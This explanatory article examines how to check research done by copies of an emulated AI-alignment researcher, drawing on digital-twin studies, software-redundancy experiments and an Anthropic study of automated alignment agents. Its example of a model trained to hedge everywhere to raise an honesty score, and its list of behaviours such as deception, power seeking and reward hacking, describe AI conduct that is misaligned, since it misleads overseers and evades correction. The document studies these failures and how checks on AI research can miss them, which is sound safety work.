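# Independent checks on the work of emulated researchers

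## What an emulated researcher is and why its copies share its errors

An emulated researcher is a computer imitation of one person's research judgement, and many copies of it can run at once. The idea comes up mainly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment may need a lot of careful research in a short time, and few people do it well. A laboratory with a working imitation of one trusted researcher could run ten thousand copies for a week and get nearly two centuries of her working time.

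All of that work would still come from one person's way of thinking. The copies share her training, habits and gaps in knowledge, so they will tend to make the mistakes she would make and to overlook them when they review the work. Approval from ten thousand copies may therefore be little stronger evidence than approval from one. Anyone who wants to rely on the result needs an outside check, meaning a test of a research claim whose outcome does not depend on the emulated person's judgement. The main candidates are experiments, proofs that a computer program verifies line by line, and review by living people with different training or by unrelated AI models.

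### How one might build an emulated researcher

The most literal way to emulate a researcher is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats emulations as a fast, scalable form of human labour that might have human-like values by default. He thinks it unwise to rely on them, partly because developing them may require holding back AI development for longer than anyone will manage.

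A cheaper route is to train a model on a person's recorded work (papers, notes, messages, referee reports) until its output resembles what she would have written. It is cheaper still to skip the training, put her record or a description of her in the prompt, and instruct the model to answer as she would. An imitation built from records can inherit only the parts of her judgement that left a trace in them, whereas a brain emulation would inherit all of it, including what she never put into words.

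Two well-known proposals depend on imitations of this sort. Paul Christiano's HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", starts with a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. To answer a hard question about a training method, Hugh might give the statistics to one copy and the literature to another, and each of those could split its share again. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace places the idea in discussions of iterated amplification, an alignment plan that builds a capable system by repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has the previous model's help.

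Perfect imitation is impossible, so Christiano also defined a version that someone could build, in which a prediction algorithm gives its best guess at what Hugh would say after consulting the machine. In both versions every node in the tree is a copy of Hugh, so if Hugh would not think to ask whether the statistics measure the right thing, no copy will pass that question down.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) instead treats a language model as a predictor of what text the world would produce. Conditioning such a model means giving it an observation and reading off what it predicts will accompany that observation. One could condition on a researcher starting a project and then ask for her output a year later, or ask what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in 2050. This is appealing because future research should be better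 than today's.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get a model to predict the future. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly produced what a present-day author would write under a future date. Training on text that carries its date and web address might help. But a real prediction would also be risky, because the future may contain AI systems whose output nobody should read. They therefore prefer to have the model predict humans who work without such systems.

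Conditioning is also limited to what the model could observe, such as a document with a certain title, so nobody can condition on a fact, such as the document being right. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote a report containing a supposed solution, but they had no way to tell whether this was the model's best attempt. The same limit applies to errors, because an accurate prediction of what a group of researchers would write includes the mistakes they would make and fail to notice.

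### What exists in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain or built an imitation of a person good enough to play Hugh. There is a large literature on "digital twins", language models given enough data about a real person to answer questions in that person's place, but nearly all of it concerns survey answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) started the field with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and then simulated them. They first reported that the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a simulation with both interview and survey data picks the participant's own answer 72.8% of the time, against 79.5% for the participants themselves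 on a retest, a ratio of about 92%. Giving everybody the sample's most common answer, which uses no information about any individual, scores 59.3%, or about 75% by the same ratio. In games with real money at stake, the extra personal data brought no improvement.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test in which people who had already answered more than 500 questions took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Twins with the full personal record scored 0.748 on a measure of closeness that runs from 0 to 1. The same model scored 0.734 with no personal data, and random answers scored 0.629. Across people, the correlation between twins' answers and their humans' answers averaged only 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where a low average error can come from predicting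 how people in general answer.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, identified which part of a person's answers models fail to reproduce. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it, then measured how much of the deviation recurs when the same person answers again. Most of the recurring part is specific to the question; for example, someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The models recovered about a tenth of it. Fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, reduced that share in both cases where they could compare a model before and after. The study covered opinions and preferences, and research judgement could behave differently. But a blind spot is the kind of thing that shows up on particular questions and barely affects a general description of a person.

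Imitating someone's conversation seems easier. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had 20 friends and colleagues chat with it. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily happen by chance, though so few rounds could reveal only a large difference. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett could tell his real answer from four by GPT-3 only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. GPT-3 only had to sound like Dennett, which is much easier than catching the errors he would catch.

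Two studies come closer to simulating researchers. One of them, *MirrorMind* (2025), modelled 200 scientists from their publications and tested whether a model could pick out, from ten candidate papers, the one each scientist wrote next. It was right 49% of the time with one underlying model and 52% with another. Without the stored record of each scientist, those models still scored 37% and 42%, while guessing would give 10%, so most of the success needs no elaborate model of the scientist.

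For *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the first-author papers of 217 AI researchers. They held back each researcher's most recent topic and had models reason about it as that researcher would, given the earlier work. Three senior doctoral students rated 100 outputs per condition. They judged that the researcher's thinking pattern had transferred successfully in 0 to 2% of cases, or 1 to 4% when the model could also draw on the researcher's other papers on the new topic. Most of the other outputs imitated the researcher's earlier methods or were failed attempts at something deeper. Training small models on a single researcher's papers mostly improved the match in wording.

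The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the raters agreed with one another only moderately, the strongest model tested dates from 2025, and a published introduction is a tidied account of how somebody thought. More importantly, both studies test whether a model frames or picks problems as the researcher would. Checking an emulated researcher's work requires knowing whether it accepts the same flawed arguments as the original and rejects the same sound ones, and no published study appears to have tested this. Most of the evidence on how to check emulated researchers is therefore indirect and comes from human scientists and from ordinary AI research agents, which don't imitate anyone in particular.

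Copies of an emulated researcher would share errors even if they imitated her poorly. If an imitation misses most of what is peculiar to her, it falls back on what the underlying model produces for everyone, and all the copies have the same underlying model. Their errors would then come partly from her and partly from the model, and the copies would share both kinds.

### Chance errors and blind spots

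Joan, an invented alignment researcher, is careful with data but has one persistent weakness: she assumes that a benchmark measures the property in its title. An emulated Joan tests a new training method on an "honesty benchmark", where an automatic grader marks each answer honest or not according to a written rule. The share of answers marked honest rises from 62% to 81%. The draft reports 91% instead of 81% because the copy that wrote it read the wrong column. The draft also concludes that the method makes models more honest.

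A second copy of Joan reviews the draft, reruns the analysis, gets 81% and corrects the number. Misreading the column was a chance error, caused by something that varies between runs, so there was no reason to expect the second copy to make it too. Rerunning the work is a good way to correct such errors, and it is easy when the worker is a program.

The second copy does not change the conclusion. Suppose that the grader's rule counts any admission of uncertainty as honest, and that the training taught the model to hedge on every question, including those it can answer. Joan would not have thought to check the rule, so neither copy does. This is a blind spot, a kind of error that a person, and therefore a faithful imitation, systematically makes or overlooks. A third copy will accept the conclusion, and the next thousand probably will too.

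A blind spot doesn't have to be total. People do catch their own conceptual mistakes, often by coming back to a draft a month later, and Joan surely knows in the abstract that benchmarks can mislead. Perhaps one copy in fifty does question the grader, so that about ten of every five hundred reviews contain the right objection. Somebody then has to decide whether those ten are right or the other 490 are, and if another copy of Joan decides, that copy will probably reject the objection. Running more copies can therefore help to raise a doubt that Joan seldom has, but it doesn't help much in getting that doubt taken seriously.

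Nobody has measured how much of a person's research errors are stable in this way. In survey data, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61% of the variance in how people deviate from the average answer persisted when they answered again, typically about four weeks later. The other 39% was noise, which asking twice would help to average out.

Research agents also provide some evidence about what extra copies add. *rTaste* (2026) gave models a recent paper on language processing, with its code, and had each one propose five inexpensive experiments to show whether a research direction deserved more investment. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team. On average, the teams did not propose measurably better experiments. This result would be expected if team members share their weaknesses, though the study tested choosing experiments rather than catching errors, and it could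 have missed a small benefit. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists shared weights and training data among its reasons to expect undetected errors in automated alignment research, whether or not the research uses an emulated person.

### Five kinds of claim

Joan's draft contained a measurement that was correct after the repair and, in a neighbouring sentence, a wrong conclusion. A research paper usually makes several kinds of claim, and a check that works on one kind may be useless on another. The examples below could all come from Joan's project.

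| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measured result | What happened in an experiment that someone ran | After training, the share of answers that the grader marked honest rose from 62% to 81%. |
| Derivation | That a conclusion follows from stated premises | If the grader mislabels at most 5% of answers in each test, the share that truly meets its rule rose by at least 9 percentage points. |
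| Extrapolation | That a result holds for systems or conditions not yet tested | The method will work equally well on a model a hundred times larger. |
| Interpretation | What a result or theorem shows about the thing one cares about | The higher score shows that the model has become more honest. |
| Choice of question | That this problem, and not another, was the one to work on | Dishonest answers in ordinary conversation deserved this year's effort more than deception by AI agents did. |

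The derivation uses only subtraction to show that the true share was at most 67% before training and at least 76% after it. Anyone can check that, whatever they think about honesty, and a sceptic can check the measured result by running the test again. Joan's blind spot affects how she interprets the result. It can also affect her other judgements, because if she mistakes a score for the property it is meant to measure, she will expect the property to carry over to larger models wherever the score does, and she will favour problems that already have a benchmark.

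Carlsmith draws a related distinction between three kinds of research. In the first, researchers judge results only by whether a number went up. In the second, which he calls normal science, they correct most errors through experiments and mathematics. In the third, conceptual research, they have to rely on "just thinking about it", and he considers humanity's record there much weaker. He is therefore more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research than conceptual alignment research.

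That seems right, but sorting by area can hide conceptual problems in empirical work. Joan's project would count as empirical, and its one bad sentence is conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar observation about automated red teaming, in which AI agents probe a model for bad behaviour. It involves many small judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did, even though the task looks well defined. An emulated researcher makes each of those judgements as the person it imitates would.

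### Miss rate, false alarm and seeded error

A check can fail by missing a real error or by raising a false alarm, which is an objection to something correct. Its miss rate is the share of real errors it lets through. Comparing checks requires both the miss rate and the number of false alarms, because a reviewer could achieve a miss rate of zero by objecting to every sentence, or raise no false alarms by never objecting.

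False alarms are fairly easy to count if someone investigates each objection. The miss rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors an ordinary paper contains. The usual solution is to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose an editor plants 40 errors in a batch of papers and a reviewer finds 26. The reviewer missed 14, a miss rate of 35%. If the reviewer also raised 13 other objections, and 5 of them identified real errors that nobody had planted, the remaining 8 are false alarms.

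The overall miss rate can mislead when the reviewer misses errors in some kinds of claim more often than in others. Suppose 20 of the planted errors were in measured results and derivations and the reviewer missed 2, while the other 20 were in interpretations and the reviewer missed 12. The miss rates are then 10% and 60%, and the overall rate of 35% is far from both. For work by an emulated Joan, the 60% is the more worrying rate.

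Seeding is also limited because people can plant only the errors they can think of. If Joan or her copies prepare the test papers, they will plant misread columns and faulty algebra. They are unlikely to plant a benchmark that fails to measure what its title describes, because that does not look like an error to them.

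## How to measure whether a check is independent

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses, and we can't tell how often it does from the two miss rates alone. Suppose a copy of Joan misses 27% of errors and an outside reviewer also misses 27%. Together they might miss anywhere from none of the errors to the full 27%, depending on how many of the same errors they miss. To measure what the reviewer adds, we therefore need the joint miss rate, which is the share of real errors that both miss.

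### The joint miss rate

Errors differ in how hard they are to find, and what is hard for one reviewer may be easy for another. For each error *i*, let *a*(*i*) be the probability that check A misses it and *b*(*i*) the probability that check B does. Assume that the reviewers don't confer. For any particular error, A's luck then has no bearing on B's, and both miss it with probability *a*(*i*) × *b*(*i*). The joint miss rate is the average of that product over all errors, which by the definition of covariance equals

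(average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

Someone who assumed independence would calculate only the product of the averages. The covariance corrects that figure. It is positive if the errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When the covariance is zero, the assumption of independence gives the right answer, and when it is negative, the pair does better than independence predicts.

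If A and B are two copies of the same reviewer, *a* and *b* are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of *a*. This variance is positive unless every error is equally hard to find, so the rate at which both copies miss an error will be higher than the product of their miss rates, however carefully we keep them apart.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for computer programs. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority output. Its advocates hoped that versions written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee treated the versions as random draws from all the programs that programmers might write, and showed that the versions fail independently only if the proportion of those programs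 that fail is the same for practically every input.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They do so 26% of the time, even though neither coin affects the other, because a tail on one coin is evidence that the 60% condition holds, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

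The gap can be much larger than one percentage point. Eckhardt and Lee modeled a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model this took seventeen versions.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. The two difficulty functions can then differ, so the covariance can be negative. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an example from an experiment on reactor protection software. When a certain output was wrong, one program always gave 1 instead of 0 and the other always gave 0 instead of 1, so they could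 never both get it wrong on the same input. A credulous reviewer and a suspicious one might complement each other similarly, though one would have to check that they do.

### Copies and outsiders compared

Suppose that 80% of the errors in drafts by emulated Joans are ordinary ones, such as misread columns, and 20% are in Joan's blind spot. If a copy of Joan misses 10% of the ordinary errors and 95% of the blind-spot errors, it misses 27% of all errors. These numbers are invented to illustrate the formula.

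| Reviewers | Ordinary errors that all miss | Blind-spot errors that all miss | Joint miss rate | Prediction from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1% | 90% | 18.9% | 7.3% |
| Ten copies | almost none | 60% | 12.0% | 0.0002% |
| One copy, and an outside check that misses 30% of each kind | 3% | 28.5% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| One copy, and an outside check that misses 40% of ordinary errors and 10% of blind-spot errors | 4% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 9.2% |

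A second copy of Joan removes most of the ordinary errors that the first one left, but few of those in the blind spot. The outside check in the last row misses 34% of errors on average, so an editor who ranked reviewers by overall miss rate would choose another copy of Joan. That would be a bad choice, because as a second check the copy leaves more than three times as many errors as the outside check.

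It is better to choose a reviewer by comparing joint miss rates directly than by the sign of the covariance. Someone who missed every ordinary error and 90% of those in the blind spot would have a negative covariance with Joan, but the pair would miss 25% of all errors, which is more than two copies of Joan miss.

The table also overstates how well the ten copies do, because it counts an error as caught if even one of them objects. By that rule a hundred copies would miss only 0.1% of errors, but a single sound objection has no effect if the other copies overrule it. If the copies decide by majority vote, three of them miss 22.1% of errors and a very large panel misses 20%, the entire blind spot. Eckhardt and Lee found the same limit for software. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

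Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the theory to checks and illustrated it with data from an earlier experiment. Psychologists had trained computer science students to verify simulated railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. The two programs contained sixteen seeded errors taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, 27 code readers and 36 testers remained. Readers missed 43% of the errors on average and testers 48%.

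From the miss rate for each error, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would both miss 24% of the errors and two testers 31%. A reader and a tester would both miss 19%, slightly below the 21% expected if their misses were independent. So adding a tester to a reader was better than adding another reader, although testers were worse on average. Testers helped because they caught errors that readers tended to miss. Readers missed 70% of the errors concerning labels for train routes and testers only 29%, while readers did better on the remaining errors. All these figures are imprecise because there were only sixteen errors, and the covariance between readers' and testers' miss rates was slightly positive for one of the two programs.

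The same data suggest that the table above underestimates the joint miss rate of two copies. The table treats all blind-spot errors as equally hard, but some will be harder than others, and any such variation raises that rate. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the railway errors into just two classes and ignored the differences within each class, the estimate for two readers fell from 24% to 21%, while the estimate for the mixed pair barely changed.

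Measuring a joint miss rate requires giving both checks the same seeded errors and recording which checks found each one. The joint rate can't be calculated from each check's average miss rate. The number of seeded errors also has to be fairly large. With 40, one would expect two copies of Joan to both miss about seven or eight, compared with three if they were independent, and chance could easily obscure that difference.

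Letting Joan's copies choose the seeded errors would distort the result further. If they plant only ordinary errors, each copy will miss 10% of them and both will miss the same 1%, so the copies will look perfectly independent. At least some of the planted errors have to come from people who do not share the blind spot.

### How many votes a panel is worth

It is often convenient to summarise a whole panel in one figure, the effective number of votes, meaning the number of fully independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the panel does. Suppose *k* reviewers each score a paper and the panel reports the average score. If each reviewer's error has variance *s*² and any two errors have correlation *r*, the average has variance *s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. An average of *n* independent reviewers would have variance *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

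*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The panel is worth *k* votes when *r* is 0 and one vote when *r* is 1. If some pairs of reviewers have more closely correlated errors than others, *r* is the mean correlation over all pairs. The panel can never be worth more than 1/*r* votes. With *r* = 0.9, a hundred copies are worth about 1.1 votes, and so are a million. Much lower correlations also greatly reduce the panel's worth. At *r* = 0.1, a hundred reviewers are worth about nine votes.

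In the invented example, the correlation between two copies' misses is 0.59, so any number of copies of Joan are together worth at most 1.7 independent votes. The correlation is a fair summary of all the errors together, but it hides the difference between ordinary errors and blind-spot errors. Eckhardt and Lee raised much the same objection to an earlier model of software failure, doubting that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures whose probability varies from input to input.

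Calculating *r* for the blind spot alone gives an even more misleading result. Each copy misses 95% of the errors in that group, and in the example chance alone determines which copies catch a given error. The misses are therefore uncorrelated, and the formula gives a hundred effective votes for a hundred copies, even though about 95 of them are wrong. The formula measures how much of the scatter in a panel's opinions averages out, but not whether the panel is centred on the wrong answer, so an effective number of votes means little without the miss rate.

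### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification, which was to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They accepted each program once it passed 200 random test cases, and they used a different 200 for each so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared every result with that of a reference program that had already been run on several million.

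Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255. Exactly two programs failed on 551 of those cases, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on 119. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% level, but the evidence was much stronger than that level suggests, since the result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

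A shared education at one university does not explain this, since the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared at both universities. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles where the specification asked them to compare the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

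*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study of the faults, found a less obvious kind of dependence. Some programs failed together because their programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but others failed together even though their errors looked quite different. Certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the problem at once, so programmers made mistakes in different parts and their programs still gave wrong answers on the same input. Reviewers could likewise approve the same flawed paper for unrelated reasons. Measuring their independence therefore requires comparing which errors they miss, since interviews showing that they think differently would not be enough.

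The experiment provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes the critics as calling the work a casual classroom exercise and the testing inadequate. The critics thought a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

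Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 cases were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing, and that the programs were more reliable than any for which the UCLA group had published failure rates. Their specification was short because it described only what to compute. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for diversity. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later collected the relevant data on another set of programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

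Knight and Leveson seem clearly right that one cannot assume independence. The usual strength of the dependence is less certain, and they said that their result might not extend to other programs. Bishop points out that the launch problem may have been close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake about one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Faults in separate programs then tend to become visible on the same inputs. He also reports that later experiments with a stricter development process produced fewer shared faults. In one, a system of three versions failed on average about 13 times less often than a single version.

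Diversity also helped in the original experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of cases, and the average majority vote among three programs failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001%. These are averages, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity*. They conclude that the dependence in a particular system has to be measured.

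The 27 students were different people, but they found the same things difficult. Copies of one researcher are even less independent, because they also share everything particular to her. An outside reviewer doesn't share those traits but may still struggle with what most people find hard, so it would be unwise to assume the covariance is zero just because the reviewer is a different person or a model from another developer.

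### Where the emulated person's judgement gets back in

A measured joint miss rate applies only to the check as it was set up during the measurement. If the emulated researchers run the check themselves, their judgement can affect what they ask the checker, how the checker reaches a verdict, and how they interpret the verdict.

In the software experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification every team worked from was the main source of shared faults. In a German study of reactor software, the specification accounted for only 12 of 104 faults, but for 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a reactor protection program, and every fault that remained when the organisers compared the results came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. One earlier experiment used three specifications, each in a different notation,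 but the same person had written them all, and Knight and Leveson judged the independence to be "syntactic only".

An emulated Joan who sends her honesty paper to an outside statistician can do the same thing without meaning to. If she asks whether the score rose from 62% to 81%, the statistician will correctly say yes. The last check in the table misses 10% of blind-spot errors. Suppose that for half of all blind-spot errors, her question steers the checker away from the relevant part of the paper. The check then misses 55% of them, and the joint miss rate rises from 5.1% to 13.7%.

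A reviewer can ask the right question and still use Joan's method to answer it. If the question is whether the model became more honest, but the reviewer has to use her benchmark and her grader, the result will be 81% again. A reviewer who works through her checklist will look where she would look. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for a similar flaw. The experimenters had treated an output as correct whenever two program versions agreed on it, so an error that both versions shared could go unnoticed.

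An outsider may find a flaw and describe it clearly, only for a copy of Joan to dismiss it as a misunderstanding. Suppose a copy decides which objections to act on, and accepts all the sound ones about ordinary errors but dismisses four in five of the sound ones about the blind spot. The check's effective miss rate for blind-spot errors then rises from 10% to 82%. The joint miss rate becomes 18.8%, almost exactly what it would have been if a second copy of Joan had done the check.

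## Running experiments

Experiments are attractive as an outside check because their outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. If an emulated Joan expects a model to score 80% and it scores 60%, more copies agreeing with her wouldn't change the result. But somebody has to decide what to measure, under which conditions, and how to interpret the result. If copies of Joan make those decisions, the experiment may confirm a mistaken claim that came from her blind spot.

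### From a claim to a test

Suppose Joan's draft claims that a new training method makes models more honest, but the trained model has actually learned to hedge on every question. The claim doesn't specify what to observe, so testing it starts with deriving a prediction. A copy of Joan would probably predict that the share of answers marked honest will also rise on a fresh set of questions. It will, because the model will hedge on those too. An outsider might ask how a model could score well without being honest, and predict that the trained model will still give plain answers to the questions it got right before training. The model will hedge on these as well, so the prediction will fail. Both tests need the same skills and about the same resources, but only the outsider's can detect the error.

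The next step is to fix the pass condition before anyone sees a result. The outsider might require a plain, correct answer to at least 90% of the questions that the untrained model got right. Without a threshold, Joan could call a result of 84% a small side effect while a sceptic called it a failure. It also helps to decide in advance how many questions to use, how to score a partly hedged answer, and what to do if a run crashes.

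Someone other than the author should then run the test, on data the author never saw. People who develop a method on one set of questions tend to fit it to the peculiarities of that set, often without noticing. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on long programming tasks, shows that visible tests can mislead. Weak and strong models both scored close to full marks on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated them. Fresh questions are not enough, though, if Joan still specifies the conditions. Her method might stop working in long conversations, for example, and a tester following her single-question protocol would never find out.

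The tester has to record every run, including the failed and abandoned ones, because otherwise the author can repeat the experiment until it passes. Somebody also has to interpret the result. If the trained model gives a plain answer to only 55% of the questions it used to get right, a copy of Joan might decide that the model has become appropriately modest. An outsider should therefore write the pass condition and include what follows from a failure.

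### What a failed prediction leaves open

Suppose an outside team tries Joan's method on a model a hundred times larger and finds no improvement. The method may not carry over, but the training settings may also have been wrong for the larger model, the grader may mishandle its longer answers, or the team's code may contain a bug. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A hypothesis implies an observable result only when combined with other assumptions, such as those about the instruments. When the prediction fails, we can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all beliefs, and claimed that we can keep any statement by changing enough of the others.

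In practice, people blame a failed prediction on the assumption they trusted least, so the conclusion still depends on Joan's judgement. Suppose, for simplicity, that the prediction comes true exactly when the method works on large models and the team's settings suit this one. Joan gives the method a probability of 90% and the settings 60%, and treats the two as independent. She then expects a failed prediction with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 46%. The probability that the method works but the settings are bad is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, so after the failure she still gives the method a probability of 36/46, or 78%. An outsider who started with 50% for the method and 95% for the settings would end at 5% after the same experiment, and both would have updated correctly.

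A separate test of the settings would bring them closer together. The team could use the same settings to teach the large model a simple behaviour that such models learn easily. If success raised Joan's confidence in the settings to 99%, the failed experiment would leave her only 8% confident in the method. It is best to run such controls before the main experiment, so that nobody first questions the settings after seeing a result they dislike.

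A prediction that comes true can be just as ambiguous, as the rise in Joan's honesty score shows.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most extensive test of automated alignment research so far. The study came from Anthropic, and its agents ran on the company's own Claude Opus 4.8 and did not imitate any particular person. They tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal) and concealing uncertainty.

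For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. For each of three to five target benchmarks, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The agents knew the target benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They also knew from their instructions that a further benchmark, withheld for each failure, would test whether the improvement generalised, but not which benchmark it was.

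Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the withheld benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The chosen methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test and passes the conversation to a judge. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is a good reason to use several.

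Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

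This is weaker evidence of the relative skill of people and agents than it seems. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the deception gap, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct. They propose that people should choose the measures, agents should search for methods that score well, and people should then refine what the agents find.

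In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The comparison also covers only those ten failures.

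### What the withheld tests could catch

The withheld benchmarks could reveal when a method fitted the target benchmarks too closely. For prompt injection, the target benchmarks used ordinary text, while the withheld one tested the model as an agent with tools. For hallucination, the withheld questions came from a different dataset. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld questions were closer to the target ones, because they came from another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising.

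The withheld benchmarks could not show that a method had fixed the whole problem its name suggests, because Chen and colleagues deliberately required each one to test the same mechanism as the target set. For example, they distinguish between a model that lies under pressure and one that lies because somebody instructs it to, and they tested only lying under pressure. A method that had no effect on instructed lying could still pass every deception test in the study. The design was reasonable for finding out whether an improvement extends to new situations, but a pass supports only the claim that a model lies less under pressure, not the broader claim that it is honest.

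Withheld data also cannot reveal a mistake that the target and withheld benchmarks share. If both reward needless hedging, a model that hedges will pass both. Chen and colleagues anticipated that particular error and warned in their instructions for the hallucination task that hedging and refusing would not raise the score. To decide whether each benchmark measured the right behaviour, they inspected about 25 test items and 25 model responses. This is sensible, but it depends on the inspectors' judgement. If the inspectors were copies of Joan, they could easily approve a misleading benchmark.

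An earlier version of the report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. This was too strong, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. The later version refers instead to benchmarks specified in advance and drops "reliably" from the title.

None of these tests could detect some failures. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They showed transfer only up to a model 4.7 times larger. The agents also optimised models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they did so directly, so those results do not show transfer from small models.

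### Gaming the score, and working without one

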